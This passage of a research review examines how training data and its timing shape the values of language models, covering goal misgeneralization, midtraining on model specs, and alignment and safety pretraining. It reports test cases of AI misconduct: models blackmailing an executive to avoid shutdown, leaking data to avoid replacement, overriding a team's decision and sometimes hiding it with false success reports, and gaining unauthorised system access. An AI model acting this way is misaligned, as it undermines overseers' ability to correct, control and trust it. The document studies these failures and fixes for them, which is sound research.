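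If continual learning can supply a value that early training left out, it can probably also weaken one that early training instilled. Jilk accepts this and expects an AI to change its goals as people do, hoping only that a wish to preserve humanity will be among the goals that last. Good early training would not be enough for such a system, because it would keep learning from its experience in the real world.

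For a language model whose weights stay fixed after release, the question is mainly whether post-training can make up for what pretraining lacked. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, suspect that post-training may come too late to instill deep, robust values. They note that people can easily trick leading models into breaking their rules, and that further training can make a model misbehave even when nobody intends it to. They attribute both problems to developers adding values only after the model has acquired most of its skills and habits of reasoning.

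This evidence shows that values from post-training can be fragile, but it is weak support for the premise. If a little extra training can change a model's behaviour, the model has not become resistant to training. For the premise to hold, later training would have to damage values easily but be unable to build lasting ones. This is possible, and the networks that learned to rely on blurred images suggest one way it could happen, but tricking a finished model does not test for it. A fairer test would give matched models the same value-related data, some early in training and others late.

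### Values from the first token

Aydin and colleagues want developers to rewrite the pretraining text so that the model acquires knowledge and values together. Every text, whoever wrote it, would become the experience of a single "I". For example, the training text would describe the "I" sitting down to read *Moby Dick* instead of just containing the novel. A kind grandfather might explain forestry and why it is important to look after the land. In scripted conversations, the "I" would be a student, a friend or a member of a family.

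The order would matter too, because the model would train on simple definitions of honesty first, then historical cases of corruption, and only later difficult ethical dilemmas in medicine or law. Aydin and colleagues hope that the "I" would become the model's default persona and that its skills would be hard to separate from its values. Anyone trying to repurpose the model for harm would then have to work against nearly everything it had learned.

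This proposal avoids the simplest form of Yudkowsky's objection, because prediction gives the rewritten text a definite way to change the model, but it is less clear that the change would be the intended one. A model could learn to predict what an honest "I" does next and still not behave that way when a user gives it another role. Aydin and colleagues present no experiment that settles this. They also accept that a model has to acquire basic language ability first, so it can probably learn little about values from the earliest tokens, whatever they contain.

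There are also practical drawbacks. Developers would have to choose the model's values at the start, and customers might find the model harder to adapt to their purposes. Aydin and colleagues think this loss of flexibility is part of the purpose, since a model that anyone can redirect is also easy to misuse. They don't think developers need a formal code of values, because children can become decent without reciting one.

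Byrnes imagines a brain-like AI that learns 1,000 times as fast as a person, so it could go through 20 years of experience in about a week. Raising it through real contact with people would be much slower. Even 1,000 hours of live conversation would take about six weeks, unless several copies could talk to different people at once and then combine what they had learned. Developers who skipped the conversation would have a large advantage. Byrnes suggests that the AI might learn mostly by watching videos, with labels showing which people are worth admiring, but doesn't know whether this would work.

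Rewriting text avoids the wait, but people could not rewrite a whole pretraining set by hand, so Aydin and colleagues propose using existing language models. They acknowledge that these models are easy to misuse, but argue that this is no obstacle in a protected setting where nobody is trying to trick them. That may be true of deliberate attacks, but the models could also leave things out without being attacked. If they lack a value because their own training omitted something, their rewritten text may omit it too, and the new model would be trained without it from the start.

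## What an AI values when its training leaves the question open

Training text can contain many examples of good behaviour and still leave open what a model should learn from them. If an assistant is honest in every conversation it trains on, it may come to value honesty, or it may only learn to be honest in conversations. Both dispositions would produce the same replies, so adding more conversations of the same kind will not distinguish between them. The difference may show only when the model does another kind of task, such as managing a company's email.

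### Evidence that fits two values equally well

Suppose a learner could acquire either the value its developers intend or another value that also fits the training. Before training, the odds of the intended value are 3 to 7, a probability of 30%. Bayes' rule updates these odds after each training episode, as it did with an animal's cues about its world. If both values make the rewarded behaviour equally likely in every episode, the odds are still 3 to 7 after a million episodes. One further episode in which the rewarded behaviour is 20 times as likely under the intended value changes the odds to 60 to 7, a probability of about 90%. A second episode like it raises the probability to more than 99%.

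A neural network's prior is its tendency to find some solutions more easily than others. Unlike the prior in this calculation, it isn't written in explicitly but comes from the network's design, its training method and whatever it learned earlier. The calculation also ignores the order of the episodes, because Bayes' rule gives the same answer in any order, but networks trained on blurred photographs before sharp ones show that order can matter. The rule still explains why the amount of training data is a poor guide to whether a value has formed as intended.

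### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstration of this problem in agents that learn from reward. The experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

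The researchers then put the coin in random places, and the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles competently, so it had kept its skills. It had apparently learned to go right, which had always led to the coin in training. This is a case of substitution. The reward was not at fault, because the agent had only ever earned it by reaching the coin, and the missing input was levels with the coin somewhere else.

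When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent pursued the coin much more reliably, and a larger share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. The 2% result fits the calculation reasonably well, since 2% of a long training run still includes many informative episodes.

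The failure is easy to underestimate because an agent can get the coin by accident. In another repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. It picked up coins that were in its way and ran past the others. Langosco and colleagues accounted for accidental pickups by calculating how often an agent would hit an invisible coin.

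The 2% of varied data that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule, because other tasks needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to that corner. When they let the cheese appear in a larger area around the corner, the agent improved, but it kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

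Another maze experiment shows the effect of the prior more directly. Researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the way it learned.

Even the parts of a single agent can learn different values from the same training. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose its actions and another that estimated how much reward was coming. The estimates were highest beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far. Instead of learning to value the coin, the part that estimated reward had learned to value the wall, and the part that chose actions had learned to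 go right.

### Blackmail by email

Langosco and colleagues created the gap in CoinRun on purpose, but the developers of a large language model may create one by accident. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described tests in which 16 models from several developers managed email for fictional companies. In the best-known test, the model had instructions to serve American interests. It then read emails saying that the company was changing direction and that an executive named Kyle would shut the model down that afternoon. Other emails revealed that Kyle was having an affair.

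Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 79%. Several models from other companies also used blackmail, including Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%, but GPT-4o did so in only 15%. When the model faced neither a shutdown nor a conflict over goals, it did not misbehave.

These rates do not measure how often a model would behave this way in real use. The researchers wrote the emails to imply that blackmail was the only way for the model to protect its goal, for example by making the chief executive unreachable. When ethical options were available, the models preferred them. But the same models normally refused harmful requests and often acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was wrong, so something that usually restrained them had failed.

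### Three explanations for the misconduct

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible reasons why the Claude 4 models did this. Training meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally encouraged it. Other training, such as training in skills, might have caused it as a bad side effect. Or safety training might have left a gap that the models filled with their *pretraining prior*, the behaviour a model learns from pretraining text and falls back on when post-training gives no guidance.

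Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, in which the model did not use tools such as an email account. This had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat. Claude 4 also worked as an agent, and its developers had assumed that good behaviour in chat would carry over to that work.

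On this account, the model treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a theory that would explain this. It holds that the assistant is only one of the many personas a model learned in pretraining, and that the model may switch to a different one if a situation is unlike anything in post-training.

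Kutasov and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved significantly more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the character called Claude. But the model still misbehaved fairly often under that name, so losing the character explains only part of the misconduct. The name Claude could also have made the model suspect a test, and Anthropic had earlier found that Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested.

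They also tried changing the prior. They took a model fresh from pretraining and trained it on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then on ordinary chat transcripts. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. The model misbehaved significantly less than one that had the same chat training without the stories.

This is good evidence that what a model has read about AI affects what it does in unfamiliar situations. It is less direct evidence about why Claude 4 went wrong. Kutasov and colleagues think the model most likely learned from science fiction to expect bad behaviour, but they added good stories without removing the bad ones. Good stories could improve a model's behaviour even if bad stories had never harmed it.

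Researchers tested the other two explanations by giving four versions of a smaller Claude model more training by reward, in environments that targeted harmlessness. The improvements from earlier repairs persisted, and the version that had not been repaired also behaved better, so the harmlessness training probably did not cause the misconduct. But this run left out the environments that teach skills, so it is a much weaker test of whether skills training had a bad side effect.

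### Which repairs worked

Kutasov and colleagues then compared several kinds of extra training for Claude Sonnet 4. They measured the model's average rate of misconduct across tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. These averages are not comparable with the 79% blackmail rate in the earlier test.

| Extra training | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
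| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the assistant does nothing wrong | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The first repair in the table was surprisingly weak. It used about 10,000 transcripts of situations very like the tests, and the assistant behaved acceptably in every one. For the next set, the researchers added instructions encouraging the model to think about its values, then removed them before training on the replies. The assistant acted no better than before, but it was more likely to explain its actions instead of ignoring the chance to misbehave.

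Underdetermination is a plausible explanation. An assistant that carries on with its work and never mentions the affair might disapprove of blackmail, or might just be busy with something else. If the assistant instead explains that using someone's private life as leverage would be wrong, far fewer values fit the transcript.

In the advice transcripts, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences do more without human approval. The assistant discusses how to speed up approval and lets the people responsible decide how much the defences may do without it. Claude wrote these replies and then revised them to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should act and why. Training on the unrevised replies gave a misconduct rate of 19%, hardly better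 than with no extra training.

The success of this advice complicates the idea that Claude 4's missing input was tool use. The advice was all chat, and the assistant never had to act. If the model had lacked only examples of using tools, 3 million tokens of conversation should not have helped so much. It may have lacked good reasons for behaving well in difficult situations, and this became visible once it had tools. Or different inputs may be able to fill the same gap.

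Kutasov and colleagues tested tools more directly by adding descriptions of tools that the model never needed to chat-based safety exercises. The users' requests stayed the same, but the model improved somewhat faster on the misconduct tests. However, they also made the background instructions longer and more varied, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the tools. They do not report running the cleanest test, which would be to repeat Claude 4's safety training with tool use added and everything else unchanged.

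A repair can also improve a model's behavior on a test without improving it much elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first production model to get the broader repairs. In the experiments with Sonnet 4, the model trained on advice also did better in a wider automated assessment than models trained on the test-like dilemmas.

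In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to behave better, so they had not simply memorised it. But they gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they believed, and this difference remained even in Opus 4.5. A model can therefore know what values its developers want Claude to have without fully adopting them.

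### Two values from the same cheese

In that experiment, the model was trained on the documents before it learned from examples of good behaviour. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such documents can determine which value a model takes from the same examples. The researchers used midtraining to give models documents that discuss a model spec, which is a description of how developers want a model to behave.

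Two specs gave different reasons for the same preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. In one, the reason was valuing affordable things; in the other, it was liking things associated with America. Two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, were each trained on documents about a different spec. Both were then trained on the same conversations about cheese.

The models generalised differently. The one that had read about affordability preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The other supported more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models that read the documents but never trained on the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly, so those conversations strengthened the values even though they were consistent with both.

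A calculation with invented numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose that, before any of this training, the model has a 3% chance of holding each value and a 94% chance of holding neither. Suppose also that a model with either value is 20 times as likely to have the cheese preferences as a model with neither. After the cheese conversations, the probability of each value rises to about 28%, and the two are still equally likely.

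Now suppose the documents first raise the probability of the affordability value to 30%, leave the American value at 3%, and reduce "neither" to 67%. The same cheese conversations then raise affordability to about 83% and the American value to about 8%, so affordability is still ten times as likely as the American value. The conversations make it much more likely that the model has one of the two values, and the documents make affordability the more likely of the two.

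Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. Their models played a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and could do harm to prevent this, for example by leaking company data. Later training used only short conversations without tools, and in one version the replies included written reasoning.

| Model | Before | Later training with reasoning only | Midtraining and later training |
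|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Li and colleagues report that neither midtraining nor later training alone came close to the combined result, although for Qwen3-32B the difference between 14% and 7% is fairly small. As in the advice experiment, training without tools improved behaviour with tools. This again suggests that inputs other than examples in the test's format can also produce the intended value.

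The advantage of midtraining sometimes disappeared with more later training. Li and colleagues kept the midtraining the same and increased the number of later training examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misconduct whether or not it had been trained on the documents. With midtraining, it needed about a tenth as many examples to get similar results.

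This result counts against the claim that later training cannot repair an early gap. But it comes from one training run at each size, and both models score almost zero on the test, so it cannot detect any difference that remains between them. Midtraining also comes fairly late in a model's training, and adding value-related data from the start of pretraining might have a different effect.

Explaining the reasons for rules also helped. Some models that had learned a spec containing only rules reinterpreted those rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules reduced the rate to 2%, while adding more detailed rules reduced it to 12%. Both additions also reduced misconduct overall, so a developer can narrow how a rule can be interpreted by explaining it or by covering more cases.

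### When the documents made little difference

A similar experiment at OpenAI had much less success. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One trained on about 340 million tokens of documents about AIs choosing to behave well, another on documents about AIs choosing to behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then received reasoning training in mathematics, coding and similar subjects.

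On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the three versions differed as expected. In chat, the version trained on documents about good AIs and the version trained on documents about bad AIs mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. One possible reason is that either kind of document makes the subject of good behaviour more prominent to the model. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

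OpenAI left out safety training to measure the effect of the documents alone. The negative result fits Li and colleagues' finding that midtraining works much better when combined with examples of good behaviour. But the missing safety training cannot be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues found a benefit from stories followed by generic chat training. The documents also differed. OpenAI's documents described AIs making choices in fictional situations, whereas Anthropic's also discussed the constitution at length and showed characters thinking their decisions through.

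The kind of reward training that comes later may also matter. Kutasov and colleagues found that their repairs persisted through later training that was itself aimed at harmlessness, whereas OpenAI trained its model on reasoning problems. Developers who want to know whether a value will last should test it after the training the finished model will receive.

### Later models in new situations

Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the original misconduct tests, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that it might still do harm in situations they had not tested. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such situations in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one, an AI agent at an AI company works on a fictional research project that will remove another model's ability to report on its own internal states. The agent has objected and lost the argument, but it still has access to the code.

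Opus 4.5 interfered without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, and Opus 4.8 in 5. Each time, the model told the team what it had done. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them, in one case by replacing the project's data with zeros and reporting that the run had succeeded.

The newer Claude models had been through the broader safety training, and none of them hid its interference in this test, but they often overrode the people in charge. The test cannot show whether the training made this more or less likely, because it included no similar Claude model without the training. The exact rates also deserve little weight, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce misconduct and developed this one largely with Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

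Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses later cybersecurity tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In three incidents, a misconfigured test environment had let the models reach the internet. In another, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic had switched off the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards for these tests. It blamed poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. That willingness resembles the behaviour in the blackmail test, even though later Claude models pass that test.

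Developers cannot close every gap by adding examples of each new situation. OpenAI makes this point in a paper on training models to be beneficial, warning that a model that appears aligned in training and internal tests may not be reliably aligned in use. Coverage is the degree to which training includes the kinds of situation in which a value should hold. It will always be incomplete for a model that people use for almost everything, so the value has to generalise to situations that training did not include.

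In December, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Seven months earlier, Kutasov and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had reported much more encouraging results. Both accounts can be true. The advice transcripts and the blackmail test have very different formats, but both involve someone who could reach a goal by breaking the rules. Success on the test is therefore good evidence that a lesson about such temptations can carry over from conversation to action, but much weaker evidence about values that the advice did not discuss.

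## Experiments that withhold, remove or delay value-related training data

Anthropic and OpenAI gave their extra documents to models that had already been through most or all of pretraining, so those experiments can't show what the same models would have valued if pretraining itself had been different. Testing that requires withholding data from the start of training, which is the closest thing we have to raising an AI in deprivation. Several groups published experiments of this kind in 2026, all with small models, because training even one model from the start is expensive.

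### Removing talk about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that language models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much text about AIs behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, for about $35,000 per model.

For one model, the researchers used keyword lists to remove nearly all discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other non-human minds. This removed about 9% of the pretraining text, which they replaced by repeating other documents. Two more models were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One set of documents described AIs that did something harmful in a high-stakes situation. The other described AIs that could have done the same but chose not to, and explained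 why.

Before post-training, the researchers told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 questions. Each question offered a good action and a harmful one that would be useful for a wide range of goals. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly pass on the model's own goals. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

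| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Talk about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, so some of that text in ordinary web data was leading the models to make worse choices. Without it, the model may have relied on training text about how people ought to behave. But adding good examples helped far more, even though that model was also trained on all the usual text about dangerous AI. For these questions, the lack of good examples seems to have mattered more than the presence of harmful text.

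The good documents may have worked partly because they resembled the test. Each matched question had about 2,800 of them, and the textbook questions, though new, concerned the same general subject. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including classics such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion written in, and got much weaker results. Many of the words in fiction go to plot and scenery, so the stories may have contained too little about AI. Or the models may have been too small to apply a lesson from an adventure story to a question about deceiving developers.

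A personality test also suggests that the models had learned something fairly narrow. The good documents lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but hardly affected broader traits such as agreeableness. The model trained on almost no text about AI answered closer to random, and scored worse than the ordinary model on the unpleasant traits. Tice and colleagues think it had learned little about how an AI should behave. The same lack of data that improved its choices in another test therefore seems to have left its dispositions unformed.

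### Removing harmful text

Developers also remove text that is harmful in itself, such as instructions for violence. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered out some harmful text and rewrote some to explain why it was dangerous. They also added conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request, and marked harmful passages with a warning tag. The success rate of attempts to get harmful replies fell from 38.8% to 8.4%.

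In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same material to test timing. They trained four models, each with 1.7 billion weights, on 600 billion tokens. They added the treated material at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never, and used only safe text until then. The model that never got the treated material had trained on the least text about harm, but before post-training it was the most likely of the four to continue a harmful request.

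One explanation is that a model must be able to recognise harmful content to avoid it. Sam and colleagues cite *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, a 2025 paper by Kenneth Li and three colleagues, for the finding that a model trained without harmful content may understand it poorly and so comply more readily with harmful requests. According to Tice and colleagues, the same paper suggests that training on toxic text helps a model form a clear internal representation of it, which makes the behaviour easier to target in post-training. If this is right, some bad examples are among the inputs the design expects, because a model may need a concept of cruelty to learn to value avoiding it.

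Filtering can also fail because a model works out what the developers removed. To study this, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, built an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They classed a statement that a drug causes heart failure as harmless, since a patient might need to know, but classed answering someone who asks which drug would cause it as harmful. They trained models with 135 million weights on about 2.5 billion tokens, then taught them to refuse harmful questions.

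One model was trained without any harmful answers. When the researchers started its reply for it, it still gave a harmful answer 31% of the time, rising to 43% after some further harmless training. It had apparently learned to reverse the harmless statements. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect from the training data brought both rates close to zero, but the model's accuracy on ordinary medical questions fell from about 73% to 54%.

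These results are consistent with the benefit that Tice and colleagues got from filtering, because the two kinds of filtering removed different things. Stories about treacherous AIs are examples of AI behavior, which a model that speaks as an AI may imitate. A recipe for poison is mostly information about the world, so removing it does little to change the assistant's values and may make the assistant worse at recognizing that it is helping a poisoner.

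### The same reflections, early or late

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) is a fairly direct test of the model-raising proposal, which holds that developers should supply values from the first token. The researchers wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, dignity and power. A separate language model read parts of web pages and wrote a short first-person reflection on each, judging it by the constitution. The researchers inserted these reflections into about 10% of the documents, some harmful and some harmless. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.5% of the training text. A special marker preceded each reflection and later introduced the assistant's replies in post-training.

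The researchers trained five versions of the model at each of two sizes, 1.7 billion weights with 100 billion tokens and 3 billion weights with 500 billion tokens. One version was trained on reflections throughout pretraining. A second got them only in midtraining, when the researchers brought back the same documents and trained the model on the reflections alone, so these two versions learned from the same tokens. A third got the reflections at both times. Two control versions got none, and one of them also learned nothing from the harmful documents. All five then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant's replies followed the constitution.

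In one test, the models had to choose which of four actions fitted the constitution, without seeing the constitution itself. Among the larger models, the one with early reflections was right 67% of the time and the ordinary one 55%. On a harder set of questions, the early model beat the late one by about 14 percentage points.

A second test used dilemmas about AI that neither the reflections nor the post-training had targeted. In one, an AI discovers that a trial of a life-saving drug relied on fabricated results, and must either report the fabrication or hide it so that patients can keep getting the drug. The early model chose the risky action, such as deceiving people, about 19 points less often than the late one. Adding reflections only in midtraining gave no improvement over leaving them out.

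Minder and colleagues also used the dilemmas to rank 16 values by how often each one won. This is close to what "value" means here, because the model has to give up one thing for another. Both models with early reflections put truthfulness and justice first. The others put learning and creativity first, although the constitution mentions neither. The early models agreed with the constitution's apparent priorities on 75% and 65% of the pairs of values it seemed to settle, compared with 28 to 32% for the rest. However, with only 16 values, none of these figures differs significantly from the 50% expected by chance. The constitution also doesn't rank its values, so the order of priorities was another AI model's interpretation.

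However, the ordinary model did best on dilemmas about whether an AI would resist people who wanted to change its behaviour or goals. This may be chance, since some categories contained as few as 61 dilemmas. Or a model with firmer values may be more inclined to defend them, including against its developers.

The advantage of starting early grew with scale. On the harder constitution questions, the early model led the late one by about 7 points at the smaller size and about 14 at the larger. On the dilemmas, its lead grew from about 4 points to about 19. The smaller models showed no change in value priorities. If the trend continues, small experiments will underestimate the effect of early data, but two sizes are weak evidence of a trend. The larger models were also trained on five times as much text, so we can't tell whether the extra weights or the extra text increased the advantage.

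### Persona binding

Most of the benefit of early reflections appeared only after post-training. At the end of pretraining, the larger early model answered 52% of the constitution questions correctly and the ordinary one 49%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the dilemmas, they differed by less than 3 points. After identical post-training, the gaps had grown to about 12 points on the constitution questions and 18 on the dilemmas.

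Minder and colleagues explain this with *persona binding*. On their account, the reflections teach the model one more persona alongside the many it learned from the web, and post-training has to attach the assistant to that persona. When they repeated post-training with the same questions but ordinary replies, the early model lost its advantage on the dilemmas. The early persona presumably still existed, but the assistant no longer spoke as it.

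Another experiment gives more direct evidence that the assistant was drawing on pretraining. The replies in post-training cited articles of the constitution by number. For each of five articles, the researchers removed every example that cited it and repeated the post-training. A model without early reflections then never cited the missing article. The early model still cited it about a fifth as often as it did with the examples included, but only for four of the five articles. The model can't have learned these citations from post-training, though citing an article doesn't show that the model cares about it.

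Persona binding might also explain why OpenAI's documents about well-behaved AIs had so little effect. Without safety training, perhaps nothing connected the assistant to the AIs in the documents.

The result supports the claim that later training doesn't repair an early gap, but only for later training of the size tested. The model without reflections was trained on the same 300,000 conversations about the constitution and still fell behind. Raising the share of safety examples from nothing to 60% hardly changed the scores on values. But the replies in the constitution conversations contained about 76 million tokens, while the reflections contained 2.7 billion, about 36 times as many. In the experiments with model specs, enough later examples removed the advantage of midtraining. Minder and colleagues don't report a comparable increase in post-training.

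### Was it really the timing?

The early and late models trained on the same reflections, but the late model learned from them in smaller steps, about half the peak size on average, because the learning rate stayed at its peak for most of pretraining and fell steadily to zero during midtraining. This matters because Pawlak found that resetting the learning rate almost completely repaired the damage from blurred images in image networks. Training a late model at the full rate would show how much of the gap is due to step size.

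The late model learned from the documents before it learned from the reflections, which could also matter. In midtraining, it trained only on the reflections, with the documents as context. In a smaller experiment, Minder and colleagues supplied reflections from the beginning but didn't train the model on the harmful documents. Its score on the constitution questions was close to that of a model trained without reflections. So a model may need to learn about something and learn how to judge it at roughly the same time, whether early or late.

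Competition between pathways, which can explain critical periods in image networks, is a less likely explanation here. The reflections were a new kind of text for the late model, so it must have had plenty of errors left to correct. It clearly learned something from them, because it became much harder to trick into giving harmful replies.

### Experiments in which late data worked

Tice and colleagues found that their documents still had an effect when added very late in training. They tried adding them throughout training, only in midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens after midtraining. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action on the questions with matching documents, before and after post-training.

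| Documents added | When | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 45% | 35% |
| AIs behaving well | Throughout | 9% | 13% |
| AIs behaving well | Midtraining | 6% | 24% |
| AIs behaving well | Final billion tokens | 1% | 15% |
| AIs behaving badly | Throughout | 51% | 27% |
| AIs behaving badly | Midtraining | 67% | 45% |
| AIs behaving badly | Final billion tokens | 74% | 46% |

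Before post-training, documents that came later in training had a larger effect, whether they were good or bad. After post-training, the model trained on good documents throughout did best, but only slightly better than the one trained on them at the very end. When the instructions described the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the two models were practically equal, at just over 9%.

These figures don't show that data works better just because it comes early. The model that read good documents throughout had about 5.5 billion tokens of them, 11 times as many as the others, and gained very little from the extra tokens. The documents also worked better in the last billion tokens than in midtraining, which came earlier. But they made up half of the text in the last billion tokens and only about 1% in midtraining, so the higher concentration may have compensated for the later timing.

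Post-training eroded the effects of late training more. The share of harmful choices rose from 1% to 15% in the model trained on good documents last, but only from 9% to 13% in the one trained on them throughout. Early training may last longer, or a larger amount of training may simply be harder to undo. Tice and colleagues attribute the increases to mismatched post-training data, which mostly dealt with people misusing a model, not with a model deceiving people or seeking power. This is similar to the failure of persona binding.

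Surprisingly, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs throughout training chose harmful actions less often after post-training than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early bad examples made the behaviour easier to correct, as *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* would predict. The same examples did lasting harm when they came late in training. But the researchers had only one model of each kind, and the one that saw bad examples throughout had already improved sharply at the start of midtraining, for reasons they couldn't explain.

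Sam and colleagues got some of their best results by delaying the treated material. With ordinary sampling, the models that first saw it after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, both before and after post-training. They suggest that a model may benefit from learning language and general facts before it learns about safety. After further training on school mathematics, which often weakens refusals, the model that first saw the material at 20% was the safest.

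Models that had learned the warning tag from the beginning did better when the researchers used it to filter replies. To filter, the model develops ten candidate replies at once, and the program repeatedly discards the half that seem most likely to lead to a warning tag. Models that learned the tag early predicted it more reliably, and their internal activity separated safe from harmful text more cleanly. With ordinary sampling, however, they were not the safest. Their greater ability to recognise harm did not by itself make them avoid it more, as a value would.

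Models that started on the treated material later also saw less of it. Sam and colleagues argue that amount can't explain their results, since more material didn't consistently make a model safer. But the results would look the same if a moderate amount were best and timing made no difference. Separating the effects of timing and amount would require models that get the same amount at different times.

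### Reconciling the results

The two experiments disagree less once we separate refusals from choices between values. Sam and colleagues measured whether a model would help with something harmful. Minder and colleagues also found that late data worked well on similar tests, and that models given reflections in midtraining were harder to trick than models given them only throughout pretraining. Both experiments suggest that a developer can teach refusal late. Minder and colleagues found a clear advantage for early data on dilemmas and priorities, which Sam and colleagues didn't test.

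The results of Tice and colleagues are harder to explain, because they also measured choices in dilemmas but found that late data worked well. The difference may be due to how closely the training data resembled the test. Their documents showed AIs making the same choices as in the test, or similar ones. The reflections commented on ordinary web pages, so the model had to infer what the same principles meant for an AI that discovers a fraud. A model may be able to learn a specific answer late in training but need long exposure to many subjects to apply a principle in a new situation. This would also fit the larger advantage of early data on the harder constitution questions.

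The learning rate may also explain why the two experiments differ. Tice and colleagues raised it again at the start of both late stages, to three quarters of its original peak, before letting it fall, whereas Minder and colleagues didn't. If a higher learning rate allows a late input to change a model's values, the results are consistent, and developers could repair some gaps by raising the rate.

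Persona binding explains only part of the disagreement. It can explain why good documents helped less when post-training dealt with other risks. But the late model had the same matching post-training as the early one, so persona binding can't explain why late reflections failed to change the choices in dilemmas.

*Beyond Safe Data* is only partly relevant to this question, because it compares pretraining with post-training rather than early with late pretraining. Li and colleagues inserted a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" about every hundred words in the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion weights. Their main models had 1.7 billion weights and read 100 billion tokens. Those trained to give verdicts in both pretraining and post-training caught 91% of unsafe replies, compared with 80% for those trained to do so only in post-training. The earlier training caused slightly more false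 alarms, but it also made models harder to trick at every size tested. This advantage shrank as models got larger, because those without the earlier training improved quickly with size. Minder and colleagues found a growing advantage instead. The results may differ because larger models can learn to classify text from fewer examples.

### Small models and multiple-choice answers

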